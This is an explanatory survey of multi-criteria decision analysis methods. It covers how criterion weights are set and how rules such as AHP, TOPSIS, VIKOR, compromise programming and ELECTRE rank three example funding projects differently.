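The trade-off procedure sets weights without using the word "importance". The decision-maker adjusts one score until two hypothetical options seem equally good, and the analyst solves the resulting equations for the weights. In an apartment experiment reported in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), one participant judged that cutting the commute from 15 km to 5 km was worth as much as cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000. Such comparisons are hard to make, and the analyst also needs to know how the person values each level of rent in between.

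In AHP, the answer to each pairwise comparison is a whole number from 1 for "equally important" to 9 for "extremely more important". The analyst puts the answers in a grid and calculates its principal eigenvector, which averages out inconsistencies between the answers. Our funder's ratio of 4 to 3 isn't on that scale because it falls between 1 and 2. If the funder calls all three criteria equally important, B wins on the raw scores by 65 to 63.3. If the funder instead answers 2 whenever comparing criterion 1 with another, the weights become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and A wins by 72.5 to 65.

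AHP requires n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n criteria, or 45 for ten criteria. The Best-Worst Method compares criteria only with the most and the least important ones, so it requires 2n − 3 comparisons, or 17 for ten criteria. The analyst then finds the weights that come closest to matching all the answers.

Some procedures ask for even less. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, surveys rules that turn a mere ranking of the criteria into weights. The best known is the rank order centroid, the average of all the weights that fit the ranking. The criterion in position i out of n gets

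wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

which gives 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111 for three criteria. Suppose the funder ranks the swings in the order criterion 3, criterion 1, criterion 2. With centroid weights and min-max scores B wins by 0.611 to 0.361, whereas the exact swing weights put A ahead. A ranking has no way to record that the first two swings were nearly equal, at 100 and 85 points.

Card procedures add some of that information. The decision-maker lays out one card per criterion in order of importance and inserts blank cards to widen the gaps. In the version in *A multiple criteria methodology for priority based portfolio selection* (2018), no blank card means a difference of one unit, one blank card means two units, and so on. The analyst also needs the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, which the cards don't supply. If criteria 2 and 3 are tied below criterion 1 and the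 ratio is 4 to 3, the procedure reproduces weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Analysts often use it with ELECTRE, where the weights act as votes.

### Weights calculated from the scores

An analyst can also obtain weights without asking anybody. The entropy method gives more weight to criteria on which the options differ more. The analyst divides each score by its column total to get a share p, and for m options calculates

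E = −Σ p ln p / ln m

A criterion's entropy, E, is 1 when all its scores are equal and falls as they spread out. The criterion's weight is its 1 − E divided by the sum of 1 − E across all criteria. CRITIC, another data-driven method, multiplies a criterion's standard deviation by a measure of how little it correlates with the others, so two criteria that carry the same information don't both get a large weight.

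These rules give very different weights when applied to the three projects. The last column shows which project has the highest weighted sum of min-max scores under each rule.

| Rule | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | B |
| Entropy, after min-max rescaling | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 | A |
| CRITIC, on min-max scores | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.43 | A |

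The first two rows apply the same rule to the same scores and differ only in a preliminary normalisation, although authors often call such weights "objective".

The main objection is that spread in the data does not measure importance. Danielson notes that a criterion may vary widely even though the decision-maker considers it unimportant. In the example, the analysis assumes that criterion 3 matters fifteen times as much as criterion 1, but the funder has never said so and might strongly disagree. The weights would also change if a fourth project applied, even if the funder's values stayed the same.

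Spread is a legitimate consideration in setting weights because a swing weight depends partly on the range of the scores. But a swing weight also depends on what each point is worth to the decision-maker, which the performance table doesn't show. After min-max scaling, a weight based on spread at least restores some of the differences in range that the scaling removed. When scores are divided by their sum instead, criterion 3 in the example already has an effective weight of 0.51, and entropy weights count its spread a second time.

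Danielson recommends data-driven weights as a starting point or a supplement, for instance when no decision-maker is available. Without a decision-maker, it would be more honest to run a stochastic analysis of many sets of weights than to settle on one.

The choice of weighting rule also matters in larger problems. In a demonstration of pyDecision, Pereira and colleagues list eight weights for the same criterion, ranging from 0.04 to 0.36. Six come from the library's rules and two from earlier publications. Entropy gave 0.29, CRITIC 0.14 and the Best-Worst Method 0.18.

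### How often the weighting procedure changes the choice

Different weights need not lead to a different choice. The most direct evidence is an internet experiment in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997). The 407 participants, mostly students, each named three jobs they might take and two to five criteria for judging them. They then weighted the criteria in five ways: direct rating, swing weighting, trade-offs, a version of AHP, and SMART, which gives the least important criterion 10 points and the others more. The scores and the additive rule stayed the same, so only the weights could change the result.

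All five procedures ranked the same job first for 281 people (69%) and gave the same complete ranking for 227 (56%). Direct rating and swing weighting agreed on the best job for 86% of people, while SMART and trade-offs agreed for 80%. The procedures would probably disagree more often in decisions with more options, since there were only three jobs to rank. Some participants also skipped questions, which left fewer results to compare.

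The participants could not identify a best procedure either. They rated how well the final scores reflected their own opinions, from 1 (very well) to 5 (badly), and the averages all fell between 2.4 and 2.8.

Pöyhönen attributes most of the differences to the numbers people start from. With SMART, someone might give four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70 points. With swing weighting, which starts from 100 at the top, the same person might give them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The criteria rank the same, but the heaviest weight is 0.50 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. The words in AHP cause a similar problem. When the experimenters changed the number assigned to "strongly more important" from 5 to 2.33, people still chose the phrase about as often, in 18% of comparisons instead of 22%.

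Other comparisons fit this explanation. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, 200 people used four procedures to weight criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that the ratio and swing weights were the most closely correlated, while weights derived from pricing the criteria did not correlate with any of the others. Pöyhönen concludes that any of the value-based procedures is acceptable in practice if a skilled analyst checks the answers with the decision-maker. That seems sensible, but her experiments mostly tested people working without an analyst.

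The same procedure can give a person different weights depending on which criterion is the reference for the trade-offs. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people about rent, commuting distance and distance to a shopping centre, once with the most important criterion as the reference and once with the least important. The middle criterion's average weight was 0.27 when the most important criterion was the reference and 0.33 when the least important was. For one person, the two weights differed by 0.66. Sun and colleagues then used each person's two sets of weights to rank sets of five simulated apartments. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.69, which means that about 15% of pairs changed order.

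Sun and colleagues recommend combining both references. This produced rankings closer to each of the originals, with average correlations of 0.81 and 0.87, but a compromise between two sets of answers would normally be closer to both. Since nobody knows these people's true weights, the experiment can't show that the combined weights are more accurate.

In a simulation, the true weights are known, so estimated weights can be checked against them. *Does better weight estimation mean better decisions?* (Shkurina, 2026) simulated 4.8 million decisions, each with ten options, three to ten criteria and random scores. Each simulated expert ranked the criteria by their true weights but sometimes swapped two neighbours. The RANCOM procedure turned this ranking into weights by counting how many others each criterion outranked. A refinement, RANCOM-ST, then adjusted the weights using feedback on whether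 each was too high or too low. The table gives the share of decisions in which the estimated and true weights led to the same top option under the same aggregation rule. Each range spans the results for three to ten criteria.

| Aggregation rule | Chance of swapping neighbours | RANCOM | RANCOM-ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10% | 75–76% | 87–92% |
| Weighted sum | 40% | 64–70% | 83–84% |
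| TOPSIS | 10% | 70–74% | 84–91% |
| TOPSIS | 40% | 60–64% | 79–81% |

Two criteria were 15 percentage points more likely to be swapped in the ranking when their weights were nearly equal. Even with few ranking errors, the estimated weights led to the wrong option about a quarter of the time. With ten criteria, raising the error rate from 10% to 40% lowered the weighted sum's accuracy by only another 4.5 points, so most of the lost accuracy in that case probably came from replacing exact weights with a ranking.

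The correction fixed between 50% and 61% of the wrong choices and turned just over 1% of the right ones into wrong ones. These gains are an upper limit, because the simulated expert always knew in which direction each weight was wrong. The algorithm also used the true size of the error, which no real analyst would know, to choose between a small, medium and large correction.

TOPSIS had lower hit rates than the weighted sum in every configuration, with and without the correction. Shkurina suggests that distances may absorb small errors in the weights, but these results suggest the opposite, perhaps because TOPSIS squares the weighted differences. An analyst unsure of the weights therefore takes a somewhat larger risk with TOPSIS, at least on data like these. But the hit rate does not measure how much worse a wrong choice is than the best option. With ten options and random scores, the best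 two are often nearly tied, so some of the misses would have been only slightly worse.

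## Methods that give each option a single score

Once the analyst has the scores, scales and weights, the last choice is the aggregation rule. The most popular rules give each option one number, so any two options can be compared. These rules differ mainly in compensation, which is how far a strong score on one criterion can make up for a weak score on another. This matters most for Project A because of its score of 10 on criterion 3.

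### Value functions

Multi-attribute value theory derives the rule from the decision-maker's preferences. For each criterion, the analyst draws a curve v that shows how much each score x is worth. The value of an option is then

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + w₃v₃(x₃) + …

The weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts the same as a rise from 55 to 65. A funder who thinks the first points on a criterion matter more than the last needs curves that flatten out. Suppose the value of a score is ten times its square root, which keeps the scale from 0 to 100. A's 10 on criterion 3 then has a value of 32, and each of B's 65s has a value of 81. B comes first with 80.6, followed by A with 76.3 and C with 74.5. Each weight still measures the value of going from 0 to 100 on its criterion, so the winner changed only because of the curves.

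Adding the values makes sense only if the criteria satisfy mutual preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* defines this to mean that the trade-offs within any group of criteria do not depend on the levels of the other criteria. If the funder would give up 30 points on criterion 1 to gain 20 on criterion 2 when criterion 3 is at 65, the funder must accept the same exchange when it is at 10. The condition would fail if the criteria were cost, benefit and chance of success, because a larger benefit justifies a higher cost only if the project is likely to work. When mutual preferential independence holds for three or more criteria, an additive function can reproduce the decision-maker's ranking, given some technical conditions such as continuity.

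That guarantees only that suitable curves exist. In an exchange in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Smith asks whether the independence condition is enough to justify adding the scores. Dyer agrees that it is, but has a reservation about curves that analysts define separately for each criterion. To draw one curve on its own, the analyst has to ask whether going from 10 to 20 matters more than going from 55 to 65. The answer depends on strength of preference, which a ranking of whole options doesn't reveal.

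The usual objection to adding scores is that a very good score can make up for a very bad one. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, list this among the limitations of the weighted sum. In value theory, the analyst can address this with a value curve that is steep at the bottom, so that a drop in performance there lowers the total more than the same drop higher up. If a score below some level is unacceptable regardless of a project's other scores, the analyst can exclude such projects before adding.

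Lund (1994), in *Utility Theory Violations by Multi-Criteria Hierarchical Weighting Methods*, points out that a linear additive function is the first-order approximation to any smooth utility function near the present situation. It should therefore work well for decisions with small consequences, such as a national government's choice of design for a minor water project. This argument is weaker when options differ widely, as with three projects whose scores on one criterion range from 10 to 65.

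### The weighted product

The weighted product raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

V = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · x₃^w₃ · …

B scores 65.0, C 51.0 and A 46.9. To see why A comes last, it helps to use the version in Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, which compares two options by multiplying the ratios of their scores. For A against B this is

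(100/65)^0.4 × (80/65)^0.3 × (10/65)^0.3 = 1.19 × 1.06 × 0.57 = 0.72

A's higher scores on two criteria raise its overall score relative to B's by 26%, but its low score on criterion 3 then cuts that relative score by 43%. A would need to score about 30 on criterion 3 to tie with B. Under the weighted sum of raw scores, A stays ahead of B unless its score on criterion 3 falls below 3.3.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln V = Σ w ln x. The weighted product is therefore an additive value function with logarithmic curves. It suits a decision-maker who thinks in percentages, for whom doubling a score from 10 to 20 is worth as much as doubling it from 40 to 80. This might be reasonable for income or the number of people a project reaches.

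Multiplying scores is harder to justify for reviewers' marks, because the product depends on where the scale has its zero. If reviewers had given every project 40 more points on criterion 3, the gaps between the projects would be the same, but A would beat B by 76.0 to 75.1. A zero on any criterion also makes the whole product zero. On min-max scores, A has one zero, on criterion 3, and B has two, so both get a total of zero. C wins because it isn't the worst project on any criterion. Wang and Rangaiah count sensitivity to low scores as an advantage for risk-averse applications. That is fair if zero means that something essential is missing, but a min-max zero only means that an option scored lowest among those in the table.

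The weighted sum and the weighted product often agree when no score is extreme. In Wang and Rangaiah's example with four options, both rules put the same options first and second but swap the last two. In an example with three options from Triantaphyllou and colleagues, the weighted product chooses the first option, which the weighted sum puts last. The weighted sums are close, however, at 21.5 for the first option and 22 for each of the others (the article gives 20 for the third, but its numbers add up to 22).

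### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Many analysts use AHP only to set weights, but the full method also replaces the scores with comparisons between options. The decision-maker compares every pair of options on every criterion, again using the scale from 1 to 9. Three projects and three criteria require nine comparisons, plus three for the weights, for a total of 12. Ten options and five criteria require a total of 235.

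As with the weights, the answers for each criterion go in a grid, M. The entry in row i and column k says how many times better option i is than option k. The options' priorities are the vector p that solves

Mp = λp

for the largest possible λ, rescaled to add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of an option's priorities.

If the answers are perfectly consistent, λ equals the number of items, n. Otherwise it is larger, and analysts use the excess to measure inconsistency:

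consistency index = (λ − n)/(n − 1)

The consistency ratio is the index divided by its average for random grids, which is 0.58 for three items. The usual advice is to revise the answers if the ratio exceeds 0.1. In an example from Wang and Rangaiah, someone judges criterion 1 to be 3 times as important as criterion 2 and 5 times as important as criterion 3. To be consistent, they would have to judge criterion 2 about 1.7 times as important as criterion 3, but they judge it 4 times as important. This gives λ = 3.086 and a ratio of 0.074, which is below the 0.1 limit.

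Suppose the funder's answers equal the ratios of the scores, so that A is 100/65 times as good as B on criterion 1. The entry in row i and column k of the grid is then xᵢ/xₖ. Multiplying each entry in row i by the score for its column gives xᵢ, so the row's n terms add up to nxᵢ. The scores therefore solve the equation with λ = n. Rescaling them to add up to 1 is sum normalisation, so AHP gives the same result as the sum-normalised weighted sum, which puts B first.

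Real answers usually differ from these ratios, and so do the conversions that analysts use when they have measurements instead of judgements. Wang and Rangaiah describe a common one that gives the largest ratio in each column a 9 and spaces the others logarithmically:

answer = 1 + 8 · ln(ratio) / ln(largest ratio)

A's lead over B on criterion 1 (100 to 65) and B's much larger lead over A on criterion 3 (65 to 10) both become a 9. With these answers, A wins with 0.428, ahead of C with 0.299 and B with 0.274. The consistency ratios of the three grids are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09, so all three pass the consistency test. The test can detect contradictory answers, but not ones that exaggerate a small difference.

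Value theorists object that AHP has people judge how important the criteria are without telling them how much of each is at stake. Lund gives an example with two options and two equally weighted criteria. The first option scores 1 and 5, and the second scores 2 and 3. If a point on either criterion is worth the same, the first option wins by 3 to 2.5. If each score is instead divided by the total for its criterion (sum normalisation), the second wins by 0.52 to 0.48. Lund then generated 12,000 random problems with 2 to 20 options and 2 to 10 criteria. The two calculations gave different winners in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on problem size.

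Lund used the same weights in both calculations, although a weight means something different in each. With sum normalisation, a criterion's weight is the share of an average option's value that comes from that criterion. AHP is therefore right for a funder who gives criterion 1 a weight of 40% to mean that it accounts for 40% of the value of an average project in the pool. The disagreements would disappear if the decision-maker gave weights in this sense.

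Lund describes one way to fix this, which is to ask people to compare across criteria, such as how much better one option's performance on criterion 2 is than another's on criterion 1, though they may find such questions hard to answer consistently. Wang and Rangaiah mention in AHP's favour that it can handle purely qualitative judgements, for which there may be no scores to normalise. This is a good reason to use pairwise comparisons, but it doesn't answer the objection about the weights. AHP can also reverse the order of two options when a third is added, which its inventor, Thomas Saaty, blamed on the inclusion of identical options.

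A more technical objection concerns the eigenvector itself. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) examines what happens when an analyst turns plain preferences into ratios and then strengthens all of them uniformly. The ranking from the eigenvector can reverse, even though no preference has changed direction. This can't happen when priorities are calculated from the geometric mean of each row, which some analysts use instead. The problem came up in ranking capabilities for NASA's planned Lunar Gateway station. It can't affect the three projects, because the two calculations always give the same priorities for three items.

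### Compromise programming

Distance-based methods start from an ideal point, an imaginary option with the best score in every column. For the three projects it is (100, 85, 65). In compromise programming, the analyst looks for the option closest to this point. If z is a min-max score, the shortfall on a criterion is 1 − z, and the distance is

Lₚ = [Σ (w(1 − z))ᵖ]^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how heavily large shortfalls count. When p = 1,

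L₁ = Σ w(1 − z) = Σ w − Σ wz = 1 − Σ wz

because the weights add up to 1. The last term is the min-max weighted sum, so the option with the smallest distance has the largest weighted sum, and the two rankings are identical. For example, A has a weighted sum of 0.625 and a distance of 0.375. The same argument works for any linear normalisation, because the ideal point contributes the same constant to every option's distance.

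With p = 2, the penalty for losing another point grows in proportion to the existing shortfall. As p approaches infinity, only the largest weighted shortfall counts. In *Geometric compromise programming* (2023), Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues describe p = 1 as full compensation and p = ∞ as no compensation. They link p = 1 to Jeremy Bentham's principle of maximum total benefit and p = ∞ to John Rawls's concern for the worst off.

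A higher exponent helps B, the balanced project, only on some scales. The table compares min-max scores with scores on a fixed scale, where 0 is the worst possible and 100 the best. The project with the smallest distance ranks first.

| Scale | Exponent | A | B | C | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 1 | 0.375 | 0.700 | 0.588 | A |
| Min-max | 2 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 0.422 | A |
| Min-max | ∞ | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.343 | A |
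| Fixed, 0 to 100 | 1 | 0.330 | 0.350 | 0.405 | A |
| Fixed, 0 to 100 | 2 | 0.277 | 0.204 | 0.272 | B |
| Fixed, 0 to 100 | ∞ | 0.270 | 0.140 | 0.240 | B |

On the fixed scale, B wins with any exponent above about 1.1. On min-max scores it never wins, because its 65s on criteria 1 and 2 are the lowest in their columns and become zeros. With min-max scores, "balanced" therefore means balanced relative to the other options, which may not be what the funder meant.

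The exponent is hard to justify, since few decision-makers could say whether theirs is 2 or 3. *Utility functions* (1997) defends it by expanding a utility function with separate variables around the ideal point and showing that the result is a weighted sum of compromise-programming distances. For any finite exponent, minimising the distance is also the same as maximising an additive value function whose curves are −(1 − z)ᵖ. The exponent is then a rough way to choose the shape of the curves when the analyst can't ask about them directly. At p = ∞ the method no longer fits additive value theory, because a gain on any criterion except the worst one doesn't change the distance.

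Some people don't want a balance between criteria. Salas-Molina and colleagues give the example of a collector with a limited budget who would rather have a large stamp collection or a large coin collection than a modest amount of each. For such cases, they multiply the shortfalls, so an option with no shortfall on one criterion has a distance of zero. All three projects would tie under this rule because each has the best score on one criterion.

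### VIKOR

VIKOR combines the two extreme exponents. For each option, the analyst finds the total weighted shortfall, S, which is the distance with exponent 1, and the largest single weighted shortfall, R, which is the distance with exponent infinity. Both use min-max scores. The final score is

Q = v(S − S₀)/(S₁ − S₀) + (1 − v)(R − R₀)/(R₁ − R₀)

where the subscript 0 marks the lowest value among the options and 1 the highest. Lower is better, and v is usually 0.5. A gets 0, C 0.54 and B 1. The choice of v makes no difference here because A has the smallest S and R and B has the largest of both.

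Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, describe S as the view of a majority and R as the regret of an opponent. The method makes most sense if each criterion represents a group of people and the decision-maker wants a high total benefit without leaving any group with a serious complaint. Setting v below 0.5 gives R more weight than S, which brings the opponent closer to having a veto.

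In the example, this protection doesn't work as a funder might expect, because A wins despite having by far the lowest score in the table. A's largest weighted shortfall is 0.3, while B's 65 on criterion 1 counts as a shortfall of 0.4. On the fixed scale from 0 to 100, B would come first with 0.13, followed by A with 0.50 and C with 0.88. Opricovic and Tzeng mention that the best and worst values could be fixed this way if the decision-maker can define a fixed ideal.

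VIKOR also checks whether the winner is clear enough to recommend alone. With m options, the winner must lead the runner-up by at least 1/(m − 1) and also have the lowest S or the lowest R. On min-max scores, A leads C by 0.54, more than the required 0.5, so VIKOR recommends A alone. On the fixed scale, B leads A by only 0.37, so it recommends both. Wang and Rangaiah say that users commonly skip this step and report only the ranking. Skipping it discards one of the few warnings of a close result that these methods provide.

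Wang and Rangaiah mainly object that v is subjective and that a small change in it may alter the ranking. VIKOR's inventors defend the method for a limited purpose. According to *Extended VIKOR method in comparison with outranking methods*, it assumes that compromise is acceptable and that the decision-maker wants the option closest to the ideal. Opricovic and Tzeng add that it can help someone who can't state preferences at the start, and that the result can be a basis for negotiation. On that view, the parties should discuss v, and an analyst who fixes it at 0.5 by habit loses much of the method's benefit.

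### TOPSIS

TOPSIS adds a second reference point, an imaginary option with the worst score in every column. The analyst normalises the scores, usually with the vector formula, and multiplies them by the weights. The next step is to measure each option's straight-line distance to the ideal point, D⁺, and to the worst point, D⁻. The final score is

closeness = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

which is 1 at the ideal point and 0 at the worst. B gets 0.68, A 0.31 and C 0.23. Vector normalisation already puts B first in a weighted sum, so this result alone can't show what the distances contribute. The table repeats the calculation with other normalisations.

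| Normalisation | A | B | C | TOPSIS winner | Weighted-sum winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.28 | B | A |
| Min-max | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.42 | A | A |
| Vector | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.23 | B | B |

In the first row, both methods use the same scores, scale and numerical weights, and only the rule differs. A falls short of the ideal by 1.5 weighted points on criterion 2 and 16.5 on criterion 3, for a total of 18. B falls short by 14 and 6, for a total of 20. A is closer to the ideal if the analyst adds the shortfalls. Straight-line distance squares them first, which gives A's one large shortfall more influence, and B is then closer, with a distance of 15.2 compared with 16.6 for A.

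Squaring has the opposite effect on the distance from the worst point, where it rewards one large advantage more than several smaller ones. B's lead of 16.5 on criterion 3 outweighs A's leads of 14 and 4.5, which combine to a distance of 14.7. TOPSIS therefore penalises a concentrated weakness and rewards a concentrated strength, and both effects help B in this example.

*Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (2023) separates TOPSIS into a ranking by distance to the ideal, a ranking by distance from the worst point, and the standard combination of the two. With vector normalisation, option C is closer to the ideal than option A (0.21 against 0.24), but A is farther from the worst point (0.11 against 0.06), and the combined ranking puts A second.

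This is the core of Opricovic and Tzeng's objection. TOPSIS promises an option that is close to the ideal and far from the worst, but sometimes no option is best on both counts. The formula then settles the matter without asking how important each distance is. Their example is a beginner choosing between three mountains on risk and altitude, with equal weights:

| Mountain | Risk (1 to 5, lower is better) | Altitude (higher is better) |
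|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 3,000 m |
| Middle | 2 | 3,750 m |
| Highest | 5 | 4,500 m |

TOPSIS chose the lowest mountain by 0.762 to 0.722, even though the middle one is slightly closer to the ideal. When Opricovic and Tzeng measured risk from 6 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, and altitude in kilometres above the foothills, TOPSIS chose the middle mountain. The result changed because the new scales have different zeros, and vector normalisation depends on where zero is. Changing metres to kilometres has no effect by itself. VIKOR chose the middle mountain both times.

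Later versions of TOPSIS introduced a linear normalisation based on each column's range, which removes the dependence on zero. In the mountain example, this gives the same ranking as VIKOR. Other authors proposed satisfactory levels for the two distances, though Opricovic and Tzeng still considered the relative importance of the distances an open question. Wang and Rangaiah defend standard TOPSIS mainly because its principle is intuitive and its steps are easy to follow. It suits a decision-maker who accepts the best and worst scores in the table as benchmarks and wants both to approach the best and to avoid the worst. Opricovic and Tzeng think avoiding the worst is a goal only in particular situations.

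### Recent methods and their reference points

Many newer methods keep this structure but measure the options against a different reference point. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) distinguishes the methods by this point. CODAS uses a worst point, EDAS an average option, MARCOS both an ideal and a worst point, and MABAC a "border area" between good and bad performance. The reference point does not affect the ranking if it changes every score by the same amount.

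MABAC is the clearest example. The analyst adds 1 to each min-max score, multiplies by the weight, and subtracts the border value b, which is the geometric mean of the column. An option's score is

Σ [w(1 + z) − b] = Σ wz + (1 − Σ b)

The bracket on the right is the same for every option, so MABAC always ranks options as the min-max weighted sum does. Because the border cancels out, it can't make MABAC less susceptible to extreme values, although Wang and Rangaiah say it does in their chapter on reference-type methods. An extreme score still stretches the min-max scale.

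The formulas of several other methods simplify in a similar way. The last column of the table gives the order of the three projects.

| Method | Reference point | What the ranking amounts to | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MABAC | geometric mean | weighted sum, min-max | A, C, B |
| MARCOS | best and worst scores | weighted sum, maximum | B, A, C |
| PIV | best scores | weighted sum, vector | B, A, C |
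| SPOTIS | best possible scores, fixed in advance | weighted sum on a fixed scale | A, B, C |
| EDAS | average scores | close to a weighted sum, sum-normalised | B, A, C |
| CODAS | worst scores | weighted sum plus straight-line distance, maximum | B, A, C |

MARCOS calculates several "utility functions" from the ideal and worst points. Wang and Rangaiah show that two of them have the same value for every option, so the MARCOS score is the maximum-normalised weighted sum multiplied by a constant. PIV (Proximity Indexed Value) sums the distances to the ideal point without squaring them, so it is compromise programming with exponent 1 and vector normalisation.

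SPOTIS uses the same kind of distance, but the user sets the lowest and highest possible score on each criterion before looking at the options. With bounds of 0 and 100 it gives the raw order, A, B, C. In *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues present the stability of its rankings as its advantage, since adding an option doesn't move the bounds. An ordinary weighted sum with the same bounds would be just as stable. The ranking also depends on the bounds chosen. If the experts set the upper bound on criterion 3 at 80 because they thought no project could score higher, B would beat A by 0.699 to 0.678 on the equivalent weighted sum. Dezert and colleagues suggest asking experts for the bounds and then testing how sensitive the ranking is to them. SPOTIS differs from a weighted sum when the decision-maker's ideal score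 lies between the bounds, as it might for room temperature.

EDAS and CODAS change more than the reference point. In EDAS, the analyst divides each option's distance above or below the average by that average, then adds up the weighted advantages and the weighted disadvantages separately. Subtracting one total from the other would give the same ranking as the sum-normalised weighted sum. EDAS instead divides each total by the largest such total among the options before combining them, so equal distances above and below the average can count differently. For the three projects, a shortfall below the average lowers the score 1.54 times as much as an equal lead above it raises the score. The scores are 0.72 for B, 0.20 for A and 0.18 for C. The 1.54 comes from the table and not from anybody's preferences, although a decision-maker might well dislike below-average performance this much.

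CODAS compares options by their straight-line distance from the worst point. When two options' distances differ by at least a threshold, usually 0.02, it also adds the difference in their taxicab distances, which sum the gaps on each criterion without squaring them. Wang and Rangaiah report Chen and Gou's objection that this rule is backwards, because a second measure is most useful for separating options that the first leaves nearly tied. In the example, B wins clearly with a score of 0.45, against −0.05 for A and −0.40 for C.

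Wang and Rangaiah applied nine reference-type methods to a table with five options, three criteria and no dominated option. Option 2 came first under four methods (TOPSIS, CODAS, MARCOS and PROBID, which uses several tiers of ideal points), option 4 came first under four others (EDAS, MABAC, PIV and grey relational analysis), and option 1 came first under VIKOR.

Part of this disagreement comes from scaling. MABAC, PIV and MARCOS are all weighted sums, but MARCOS ranked a different option first from the other two. On the criterion where lower is better, maximum normalisation gives option 2 a score of 1 and the next best option 0.46, while min-max normalisation gives them 1 and 0.84.

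TOPSIS and PIV are a cleaner comparison because they use the same normalised scores, weights and ideal point. PIV ranked option 4 first and TOPSIS ranked option 2 first, so the way of measuring distance was enough to change the winner. Option 1 was closest to the ideal in a straight line, but neither method ranked it first.

Wang and Rangaiah conclude that trying several methods is better. Doing so can reveal a close decision, but a four-to-four split among these nine methods is weak evidence about which option is better, because the methods are not independent. For example, MABAC and a min-max weighted sum give the same ranking, so an analyst who runs both counts that ranking twice.

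## Methods that compare options in pairs

Outranking methods compare options two at a time. One option outranks another if there are strong enough reasons to call it at least as good and no serious reason against doing so. Scoring methods can rank any two options, and most let a strong result on one criterion make up for a weak result on another. Outranking methods limit this compensation and may leave some pairs unranked.

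### Why Bernard Roy proposed outranking

Bernard Roy devised the first outranking method, ELECTRE, in 1965, according to *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, 2005). Engineers at the consultancy SEMA were using a weighted sum to help firms choose new activities, and they consulted Roy after noticing serious drawbacks.

Roy (1968), in *Classement et choix en présence de points de vue multiples*, lists 49 criteria for this kind of problem, from seasonal swings in sales to how hard it would be for competitors to copy the product. Most could only be judged in words, on a five-point scale from "bad" to "very good", which the analyst coded from −2 to 2. A weighted sum of these codes treats the gaps between points as equal, and Roy warned that nothing guarantees they are.

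The scores may also be too rough for small differences to matter. Roy (1991), in *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods*, compares an option's scores to a map and the option itself to the territory. An outranking method can therefore include an indifference threshold, a difference below which two scores count as equal. Such a threshold is hard to fit into a value function, because many small differences can add up to a large one. De Montis, De Toro and colleagues, in *Assessing the quality of different MCDA methods*, mention an example by the psychologist Duncan Luce. A coffee drinker can't taste a few extra grains of sugar, but in a long enough row of cups, each with a few more grains than the last, the coffee goes from lightly sweetened to syrup. A value function that rates all neighbouring cups as equal must also rate the first and last cups as equal.

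Roy's third departure was to let two options remain incomparable. This can happen when the decision-maker has conflicting feelings about them, or is a committee or ministry with no settled view. Incomparable does not mean equally good. If Projects A and B were equally good, one extra point for A would make it the better choice, but a funder who can't decide whether A's leads of 35 and 15 points outweigh B's lead of 55 would probably still be undecided with that extra point.

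Figueira and colleagues recommend ELECTRE for decisions with at least three criteria, and preferably more than five. They add that at least one of these conditions should also hold: scores on some criteria only rank the options, the criteria are too different to share a scale, the decision-maker doesn't want a good score on one criterion to make up for a bad score on another, or small differences don't matter individually but do when added together.

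### ELECTRE

ELECTRE is a French acronym for "elimination and choice expressing reality", and Figueira and colleagues say the method's inventors chose the name for commercial reasons. ELECTRE is now a family of methods. In the simplest, ELECTRE I, the analyst applies two tests to the claim that option a is at least as good as option b.

The concordance test measures support for the claim. The analyst adds up the weights of all the criteria on which a scores at least as high as b, with weights that sum to 1:

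c(a, b) = Σ w over the criteria where a ≥ b

This total must reach a concordance level s, which works like the majority required in a vote. Roy suggests a level between 3/5 and 4/5 in practice.

The discordance test concerns the criteria that count against the claim. If b leads a by more than a veto threshold v on any of them, the claim fails, however large the majority in its favor. The 1968 version applied one limit to all criteria, but later versions let the analyst set a separate veto threshold for each.

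For the three projects, the concordance is 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for C over B and 0.6 for C over A. In the opposite directions it is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, all below a majority.

To make a choice, the analyst looks for the kernel, a set of options where no member outranks another and every option outside the set is outranked by at least one member. The kernel serves as a shortlist. Roy originally planned to study only these options more closely, since doing so for every option would cost too much.

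| Concordance level | Veto threshold | Outranking relations | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | C over A and B, A over B | C |
| 0.6 | 40 | C over A | B, C |
| 0.7 | none | A over B, C over B | A, C |
| 0.7 | 40 | none | A, B, C |

A strict setting produces a longer shortlist because fewer projects outrank one another. With a veto threshold of 40 points, neither A nor C can outrank B, because B leads A by 55 points and C by 45 on criterion 3.

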